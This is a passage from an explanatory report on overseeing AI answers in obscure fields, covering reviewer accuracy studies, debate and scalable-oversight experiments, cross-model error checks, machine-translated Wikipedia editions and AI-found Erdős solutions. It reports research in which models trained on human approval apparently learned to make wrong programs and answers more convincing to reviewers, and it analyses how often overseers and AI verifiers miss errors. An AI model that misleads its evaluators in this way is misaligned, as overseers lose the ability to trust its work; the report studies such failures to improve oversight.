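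The participants with these lists of suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants did no better after weeks of paid research than they would have by accepting every answer. The lists were part of the problem, since specialists judged that only about 40% of the questions would steer a nonspecialist in a useful direction.

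After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them online may come to trust the conclusion too. The same pattern appeared among the 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Physicians in the rare-disease trial also made more confident errors with an AI system's help.

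Another ten people did the research without seeing any answer from GPT-4. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88% of the questions right, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the model's answers may have moved both good and bad researchers toward the model's accuracy. If so, reviewers in an obscure field should do their own research before reading the model's answer. Even that may not be enough, because guessing the model's answer may also bias them.

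These experiments come closer than most to testing the effect of obscurity, since they include Lojban. But the main results combine Lojban with law and surgery, so they don't show whether people caught fewer errors in the most obscure subject.

### Training on approval

If reviewers accept many wrong answers, training on their approval could make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues reported this in both programming and reading questions. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. To imitate such reviewers during training, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed each problem's two simplest tests.

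On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after. This increase of 18.3 percentage points compares with 24.1 points on the reading questions. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase. But those programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests, and wrong programs sometimes passed all of them.

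Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, so it is uncertain whether ordinary training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiments no longer provide much support for the argument that training rewards undetected errors, though that argument doesn't depend on them.

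The objection concerns how the model was trained, so it has little effect on a simpler result. Before the disputed training, reviewers already accepted 41% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs, even though they had the passage or program in front of them and most knew that kind of work well.

### Debates about ten scientific topics

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that each model would point out flaws the judge would otherwise miss. According to Carro and colleagues, debate tended to help in earlier experiments when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, it often did no better than having the judge answer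 directly.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion in laboratories, exoplanets, and mirror images of the molecules found in living things. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

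The researchers recorded what people believed before showing them any arguments. Participants first chose between two general claims, for example about whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half of the people in each experiment held the correct general belief. If too many people were on one side, the researchers randomly removed some of that side's responses.

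Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. They weren't allowed to look anything up. In a comparison group, people questioned a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it, the true one in some conversations and the false one in others.

| What participants did | People | Correct before | Correct after |
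|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then judged a different pair of statements on the topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant, and it may be somewhat exaggerated because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The last two groups, like the first, judged the same statements before and after the debate. Across these three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Of those who began with the wrong statement, 35% switched to the right one, while only 16% of those who began with the right one switched away from it. Debate therefore seems to have helped, though by less than the headline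 figure.

The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than among people who read a debate.

Even after the debate, 39 of the 92 people in the first group chose the false statement. If a developer used their choices as training labels, more than two in five of the labels would be wrong. Suppose people judged a model's answers with the same 58% accuracy in Field B, the imaginary field where the model is right 90% of the time, and were equally accurate on its right and wrong answers. Out of every 100 answers, they would accept about 4 of the 10 wrong ones and reject about 38 of the 90 correct ones.

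### Combining several people's judgments

The highest accuracy came from combining people's votes. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes, giving more weight to confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion did not raise accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked after reading a debate.

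Voting can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that most of the group shares. When most members started with the correct general belief, weighted voting was right 86% of the time after the debate. When most started with the false one, it was right 44% of the time, up from 19% but still worse than a coin toss. The overall figure of 65.3% is the average of the two, because there were equally many groups of each kind. In an obscure field where nearly all nonspecialists share a misconception, the result could be closer to 44%.

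Confidence also helped identify which judgments to trust. Among people who had read a debate, judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of their judgments reached that level, so an overseer who relied on them alone would have to leave most questions to a specialist.

Another limitation is that no specialist checked the statements, and a few are debatable. For example, one of the "true" general claims is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a specialist would probably qualify. The topics are also unfamiliar to most people but well documented. In the supersonic debate, the side defending the truth could mention Concorde, which many people have heard of, but a debater who is right about an ancient inscription may have no comparable example.

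The single adviser was also easy to beat because the researchers assigned its position. A model left to choose would usually argue for what it judged to be true. When asked directly, without a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time. Participants would have done far better by accepting either model's answer, provided that it answered honestly. Debate is meant for cases where overseers can't assume honesty. Even so, Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who simply heard a modern frontier model argue for its own answer. The debate study doesn't make that comparison.

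### Models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would rather use a trusted but weaker model. Carro and colleagues repeated the debates with models as judges, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
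| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Gemma, the smallest of these judges, ended up with slightly worse than chance accuracy. The others already knew most of the answers, so they were poor substitutes for an overseer who doesn't know the subject. To get around this, the researchers instructed the judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude was told to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. The models may only have been following the instruction to hold a belief.

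Panels of models also had trouble with shared errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's view 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers had also given those judges different personas, so they can't tell which kind of diversity mattered.

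### The gap between overseer and model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study how an overseer's chances depend on how much more capable the other model is. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and give each a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. The ratings predict the overseer's chance of winning:

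chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *O*)/400))

where *O* is the overseer's rating at the game and *M* is the other model's. If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it is about 9%.

They then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expect a model's rating at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once more ability no longer helps. The rating can rise at a different rate for overseers than for the models they oversee, so a gap in general ability can matter a lot in one game and very little in another.

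In one debate game, the judge wins by choosing the correct answer. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges won more often, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. If this holds generally, a judge's success depends much more on its own ability than on the gap between its ability and the debaters'.

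Engels and colleagues also consider a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance together. They calculate that the best chain for debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. In the other three games, it would succeed between 9% and 14% of the time. All of these rates fall when the final model is even stronger.

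Recchia and colleagues point out a problem with applying the debate result to harder questions. The questions stayed the same while the judges improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. A capable overseer may know almost nothing about an obscure field, and a rating of general ability wouldn't reflect that.

### Checking one model with another

A second model can also look for errors without any debate. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. In their example, a Llama model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model reads the answer and gives "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error (the right year is 1941). The measure is

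surprise = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the checking model gives to each token of the answer. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the surprise is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 1 in 100, the surprise is 100. The method needs no correct answers and can catch errors that the first model makes with complete confidence.

On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, wrong answers were more surprising to the checking model than right ones 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Using the first model's own uncertainty gave 59%. A stronger checker wasn't noticeably better on these questions, and the correlation between the method's accuracy and the difference in the models' ability was only about 0.1. The method's accuracy seemed to depend instead on the two models coming from different families and making different mistakes.

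On TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with no answer options, a stronger checker did help, with a correlation of 0.63. The measure ranked answers correctly 78% of the time when the checker was much better than the first model, and 59% of the time when the two were close. In one pair with almost equal accuracy, it did worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana explain this pattern by saying that the checker needs factual knowledge the first model lacks.

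Questions about obscure facts are probably more like TriviaQA than MMLU. The checker would have to know the rare fact, but Kandpal and colleagues found that separate collections of training text tend to cover the same facts, so models from different companies may all lack it. Gorbett and Jana's models all had eight billion parameters or fewer, so current models would know more of the trivia. Gorbett and Jana also didn't test a checker weaker than the model it was checking, as a human overseer would be.

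### Combining specialists who can only rule answers out

Yin and colleagues presented their method of ruling out answers, called partitioned supervision, at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. For example, suppose a model has diagnosed 400 patients, choosing among diseases of the heart, lungs, kidneys and blood. Each case goes at random to one of four specialists, who says only whether the disease belongs to their own field.

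About 100 cases will happen to reach the right specialist, which gives a confirmed answer. In the other 300, the specialist rules out one option. Suppose that in 20 of these the model had chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong diagnosis can be any of three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out each of them. These 20 clashes should therefore be about a third of the model's errors, so it got about 60 of the 300 wrong and its accuracy was about 80%. In general,

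accuracy ≈ 1 − (*K* − 1) × *q*

where *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of ruled-out options that match the model's answer.

Yin and colleagues also show how to combine this estimate with the confirmed answers. Suppose the model was right in 84 of the 100 confirmed cases. At this level of accuracy, the 300 exclusions are about as informative as 86 confirmed answers, so the two estimates should get nearly equal weight. The combined estimate of the model's accuracy is about 82%. The researchers also used exclusions as feedback to automatically improve the design of an AI agent.

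The overseers can now estimate well how often the model is wrong, but they have identified only 20 of its roughly 60 errors in the 300 cases. To find the others, they would have to show each case to more specialists. If the only options are heart, lung, kidney and blood diseases, and the heart, lung and kidney specialists all rule out their own fields, the patient must have a blood disease. The panel can therefore do without one specialist, as long as the list of options is complete. If two are missing, some cases will be left with two possible answers. If the true disease isn't on the list, the panel will settle on a wrong one.

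A missing specialist can distort the accuracy estimate more. If nobody can rule out blood diseases, and all of the model's mistakes are wrong diagnoses of blood disease, no specialist will contradict its answers, and the formula will give an accuracy of 100%.

In a field with no specialists, people from neighboring fields may still rule out some answers. A historian who can't read a tombstone inscription might reject a translation that names a ruler born a century after the stone was carved. But ruling out answers works only when there are few options, and an inscription has countless possible translations. Most of the wrong ones contain no mistake a historian could recognize.

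## Machine-written text in languages with few readers

Oversight experiments assign people to check what a model writes, but machine-written text on the open web can stand for years before anyone who knows the language reads it. Languages with few speakers usually have little text online as well, so they combine expert scarcity with document scarcity, like the imaginary Field C. People also can't check a Greenlandic sentence by running a set of tests, as they can with a program in a rare programming language.

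### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Jacob Judah reported on its Wikipedia edition in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. The edition dated from around 2003. It had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, began managing it about four years before Judah's article. Hundreds of people had contributed, but almost none spoke the language. Wehr thought perhaps one or two were Greenlanders.

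Wehr noticed that more and more pages looked like text pasted from a machine translator. They had basic grammatical mistakes and meaningless words, and some contained random strings of letters. One article put the population of Canada at 41. He deleted almost everything.

Anyone who could read the sentence about Canada could have spotted the error. About 60,000 people could have caught the mistakes, but hardly any of them were reading the pages. The machine translator had no information advantage in Greenlandic over any literate Greenlander, but it did have one over the people who posted the pages, who couldn't write the language at all and were the text's only overseers before Wehr.

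The edition has since closed. A member of the Language Committee, which rules on proposals to close Wikimedia projects, accepted the proposal on 12 September 2025. The decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, cites the lack of a community, a seemingly negative attitude toward the project in Greenland, and the risk of harm to the language. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, a holding area for possible future use.

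AI was only partly to blame for the closure. DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) describes it as following a flood of faulty AI content, but the committee member blamed experimental Greenlandic translation programs first and newer tools such as Google Translate second. Wehr's big deletion also came before ChatGPT's release, so today's language models can't have written the deleted pages.

### Estimates for other languages

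According to Judah's article, MIT Technology Review also audited the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and judged that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. The article also reports that volunteers who worked on the editions in four African languages estimated that 40–60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers knew the pages well, but their estimate is an impression rather than a count. Neither figure is an error rate, because a machine translation can be correct, and a page counted in the Inuktitut audit might contain only one translated paragraph.

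*BYOL* (2026) provides separate evidence that models are weak in Inuktitut. It tested several models on academic multiple-choice questions. They were highly accurate in English, but their performance fell by over 50% when the same questions were in Inuktitut. Running the questions through a purpose-built translator first improved performance by 11.5% for GPT-5 and 14.6% for GPT-4o, so the models evidently knew many of the answers but couldn't read the questions. Newer models may do better. The test also had no human participants, so it doesn't measure an information advantage over Inuktitut speakers.

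Some Inuit developers want to build AI tools for Inuktitut themselves. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that community-led projects are continuing across the Inuit homeland in Canada and that the developers want the tools to stay under community ownership.

### Invented content on English Wikipedia

Machine translation also brings errors into Wikipedia's largest edition. In 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* described the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. According to a job posting, translators would earn $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and be expected to produce 5 to 20 articles a week. OKA had published more than 1,500 articles, according to the posting, about as many as the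 whole Greenlandic edition once held.

One draft, about a French noble family, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family. To avoid selecting only bad cases, Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found more problems. Some articles had swapped sources or gained sentences with no source. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had new paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

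The editors responded with a rule for OKA's translators. A translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked after the next offense, and other editors may then delete that person's work unless someone in good standing vouches for it. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that its process already included human review and that translators would now run each draft through a second model to look for discrepancies. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, but made an exception for translations from other editions.

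Errors of language were almost certainly rarer on English Wikipedia, since models write fluent English. Invented facts and sources may also have been rarer there, or people may just have caught them sooner, but there is no count for either the English or the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Lebleu's spot check shows that they weren't hard to find, but 404 Media gives no error rate, and nobody seems to have checked the sources of the Greenlandic articles before Wehr deleted them.

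The claim that errors were "caught sooner" has somewhat better support. Lebleu found one of the errors in a draft, other editors joined in, and they agreed on a penalty in the same discussion. The Greenlandic edition had been open for nearly twenty years before one person cleared it out. But editors may have missed many of OKA's errors too, and an invented citation in good English is harder to notice than a string of random letters, because someone has to open the cited book to find it.

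So when fluent readers aren't checking the text, errors can build up unnoticed even if the model knows less than any of those readers would. These cases don't support much more than that. They have no control group, such as pages that the same tool produced in a widely read language and that speakers checked in the same way. The Greenlandic case also attracted attention because it had gone so badly, so it may not be typical.

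Other small editions may be in better shape. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) used software to remove text in the wrong script and near-duplicate articles from every non-English edition, then sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived. The top tier included 113 editions in languages with very few resources, which they take as a sign of dedicated moderators. The edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language, had 6.1 million articles, most of them written by bots, and fell into the bottom tier. The ranking is a rough guide at best to machine translation, because a mistranslated page passes both filters if it is in the right script and has no near-duplicate.

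People can also write bad pages without a machine. Tatariya and colleagues cite earlier work that found the Yorùbá and Twi editions of Wikipedia were apparently written by non-native speakers, who left out marks that both written languages need.

### When uncorrected pages become training data

Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text in many small languages, so developers train models on it. This creates a loop. Someone pastes a faulty translation into Wikipedia, a developer collects the page as an example of the language, and a model learns the fault. Someone else then uses that model to write more pages. A speaker of the language can break the loop by correcting the page before a developer collects it.

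Faulty pages matter much more in a language with little text. Fifteen hundred of them would make up about 0.02% of English Wikipedia's more than seven million articles, but could fill the Greenlandic edition. Repetition strengthens what a model learns, so a wrong word form that a translator repeats on hundreds of pages could easily outweigh the right one.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear online in many languages at once. The translations were poor enough that machines had probably made them. In lower-resource languages, such text accounted for most of the translated material and a large fraction of all web text in those languages. Much of it seems to have started as low-quality English content, so a model trained on it learns from bad writing as well as bad translation.

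It is harder to establish whether this makes models worse. The best evidence comes from Tatariya and colleagues, who trained models on both the raw and the filtered Wikipedia editions. Their filters removed 29% of all articles and 12% of the characters. In the Yorùbá edition, they removed nearly 60% of the articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "reference". Models trained on the filtered text mostly did as well as those trained on the raw text, or better, and the largest gains were in the lower-quality editions. This shows that junk in a small Wikipedia can hurt a model. But the junk was mainly duplicates, templates and stray foreign text, so the experiment is weak evidence about fluent mistranslations, which the filters leave in place.

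Theory gives some reason to expect harm from those too. Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Each model overproduces the common patterns in its training text, the next model learns them even more strongly, and rare words and constructions gradually disappear. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that small languages are especially exposed, because less machine-made text is enough to swamp them and the text at risk is already rare.

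In an existing theoretical model, cutting prediction error to a tenth takes ten times as much training data if all the data is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% of it is synthetic. A large company might be able to find that much more English text, but that much Greenlandic text doesn't exist.

Jarvis and colleagues are fairly cautious about how much of this will happen. They note that the most catastrophic results often come from experiments that replace real data entirely with synthetic data, whereas developers in practice add synthetic data to real data. How collapse unfolds in particular languages is still an open question. They also warn that filtering out synthetic text could backfire, because detection software may discard authentic writing that looks unusual. A direct test would be to train one model on pages written by speakers and another on the same pages plus uncorrected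 translations, then have speakers score both.

Machine translation can also damage translation tests. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) took a standard test, whose sentences come from Wikipedia, and replaced the reference translations with ones by GPT-4o-mini. Translation systems mostly scored higher against the machine-made references, and their ranking could change. A developer who used such references for a small language might see progress that speakers of the language would not notice.

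### Asking speakers

Machine translations into languages with few speakers aren't necessarily bad. In *What's Wrong With This Translation?*, Debess, Karakanta and Scalvini (2025) tested three systems on Faroese, which like Greenlandic has only tens of thousands of speakers. The systems translated 200 English sentences, mostly from a Faroese news outlet and municipal documents. One specialist scored all the translations from 0 to 5, and 19 other speakers scored ten each.

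| System | Specialist's average score | Other speakers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.40 | 4.35 |
| NLLB, adapted to Faroese | 4.28 | 3.56 |
| GPT-SW3, a small Nordic model | 2.74 | 2.16 |

Claude was already good at Faroese in late 2024, and most of its mistakes, such as wrong word endings, didn't stop a reader from understanding the sentence. GPT-SW3 more often left things out or got the meaning wrong. Faroese may be easier for models than Greenlandic because it is closely related to Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages, which have far more text online.

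The study's results are also encouraging for oversight. The ordinary speakers ranked the systems in the same order as the specialist, and their scores for individual translations correlated with the specialist's at 0.78. They agreed with the specialist least about wrong terminology, which takes more specialized knowledge to spot. But the study had only one specialist, and only one ordinary speaker scored each translation, so it can't show how much speakers differ among themselves. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators agree much less when working in low-resource languages or marking individual errors.

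Automatic scores are a poor substitute for speakers' judgments, and it is hard to predict where they will fail. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), automatic measures matched human judgments well for Fongbe, a language of Benin. For Hausa, which has many times more speakers, every automatic measure ranked one system highest, but people preferred another. The organizers of a large annual translation contest warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that trained measures work poorly for Maasai and Bhojpuri, and they let human scores override the automatic ranking.

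### AI judges that nobody checks

Many researchers now use language models to score machine-written text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews this practice in a November 2025 snapshot of a large archive of language-technology papers. Of 650 papers that mentioned AI judges, 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of the 33 didn't compare the judge with people or with reference answers in any language, and three of those eight evaluated text in low-resource languages.

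One of the three papers used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage. Another had three models score answers in Yorùbá. The third covered 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated the judge's preferences as the correct answers.

The review concludes that researchers often skip validation for low-resource languages. Its counts don't show that they skip it more often there. Of the 19 papers that included at least one low-resource language, three (16%) had no check at all, compared with five of the other 14 (36%). The stronger evidence is that a paper counted as validated if it compared the judge with people in just one language, which was sometimes English. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and tested it against human ratings only in English, where judges were least likely to need checking.

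AI judges seem to be worse in small languages. The review cites Fu and Liu, who measured how consistent AI judges were across 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Larger models weren't reliably better. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned toward high scores when people disagreed about a text, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. An overseer with this bias lets more errors through in languages where fewer people can correct it.

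AI judges also tend to overrate their own writing. For English, a researcher can avoid this by choosing a judge from a different company, but if only one or two models can write a language passably, the judge may have to be the model under test. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous language of the Americas, so the review has no evidence on how well AI judges would do in Inuktitut.

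## Cases in which models found what specialists had missed

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten mathematical problems that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had marked as open on his website. Bloom has used the site since 2023 to collect the many hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, some famous and others barely noticed.

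The first announcements were fairly accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes an early post about problem 339, which GPT-5 had handled "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, later passed on the news but called them "previously unsolved" problems.

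Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). On his website, "open" meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil's post soon disappeared. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's embarrassing math* (2025).

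GPT-5 was right, but people misdescribed what it had done. It had an advantage over Bloom, who knows these problems about as well as anyone, but none over the people who wrote the papers it found. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) credit the model's ability to search by idea rather than by wording, which helps when two disciplines use different terms for the same thing.

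Bloom could confirm each find by reading one paper, but to confirm that nobody has solved a problem, he would have to check the entire literature, including papers that never mention Erdős.

### Seven hundred problems marked open

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematical research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website still marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) explains that few people can judge solutions to these problems, and that even they need a lot of time for each one. The team therefore checked the answers in stages.

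| Who checked | What they looked for | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| An AI verifier inside Aletheia | Possibly correct answers | 212 of 700 |
| Mathematicians, mostly from other areas | Clear errors, judged quickly | 27 candidates |
| The team's own specialists, then outside ones | Correctness, intended meaning and novelty | 13 |

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Among the other 200 answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 technically correct answers were based on a misreading of the problem, which often made it trivial. Since only 27 candidates reached the specialists, at least 36 of the technically correct answers must have been ruled out earlier, presumably because the misreading was obvious.

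The AI verifier, treated here as the overseer, approved 187 answers that were either flawed or answered the wrong question, about 27% of the 700 attempts. Even if all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it would have caught only 72% of the errors. The team didn't have time to check every answer, so nobody knows how many correct ones the verifier rejected.

In five of the 13 successes, Aletheia pointed to a solution that was already published. In three, it worked out a solution that people later found was already in the literature. In the other five, it seems to have been the first to solve the whole problem (two cases) or part of it (three cases).

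### Checking novelty and meaning

The slowest step was finding out whether the solutions were new and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as people found earlier work, rather than mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues think mathematicians probably also found the remaining five solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

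Checking whether the solutions were new understandably took longer than checking the proofs, since an earlier solution could appear anywhere in the literature, whereas a specialist can check a proof by reading it and the results it cites. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors apparently didn't realize that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The team also read through Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not copied known solutions, but a model could still reproduce an argument it learned in pretraining without giving credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

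Most of the confusion about what the problems meant came from terms with more than one standard definition. Bloom's website states which definitions it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia that information, and the AI verifier, as part of the same agent, presumably lacked it too. In other cases, the website had a copying error or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. For example, Aletheia solved a nontrivial version of problem 75 exactly as worded in one of Erdős's papers, but outside specialists then explained that he had intended something different.

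Mathematicians can avoid some checking by using Lean, a programming language for proofs in which software verifies every step. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches what the problem's author meant. Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention an agent that produced verified proofs about problem 741, which depends on how the "density" of a set of numbers is defined. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

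Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". They think the right expert could have solved any of them easily, and that none of the five apparently new solutions would make a research paper alone. Their conclusion does not cover the problems Aletheia did not solve, many of which may be open because they are hard.

The problem was obscure in the sense that few people had paid attention to it, which is a form of expert scarcity. Specialists with the right knowledge existed but were busy with other things. That made it easy for a model to find something they had missed. It also made the novelty of the find harder to check, since no group of specialists was keeping track of the problem.

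### Problems chosen for their difficulty

Bloom had criticized the use of his list to measure AI progress, because the problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released in September 2026, he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open. He chose only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and most had received a lot of attention for decades.

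A model has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%), while two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that with larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. These are the September scores, and newer models may do better.

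One of the five was Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The first *n* powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^*n*.

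Models can also outdo specialists in well-studied areas. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier had been forgotten and needed only small changes to known techniques, but they name three exceptions that were famous in their fields. One was the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Novelty should be easier to establish in well-studied areas, because people who have worked on a problem for decades would probably have heard of a solution.

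Formal checking can take a lot of work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated. The benchmark may therefore understate what models can do, because a model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before finishing the Lean version.

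Specialists still have work to do after Lean accepts a proof. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, and on a first look Bloom thought the disproofs used three distinct arguments. He and Adamczewski say it will take time to judge how different the arguments are and which ideas in them are new.

### The origin of the NIST seeds

In October 2026, a model answered a question that had puzzled cryptographers for about 25 years. The question concerned ECDSA, a method of signing digital messages that helps to secure much of the web. It relies on elliptic curves, which in this case have the form

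*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a large prime number and "mod *p*" means that only the remainder after dividing by *p* counts. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, nearly every value of *b* should be secure, but in principle someone could choose one that weakens the encryption.

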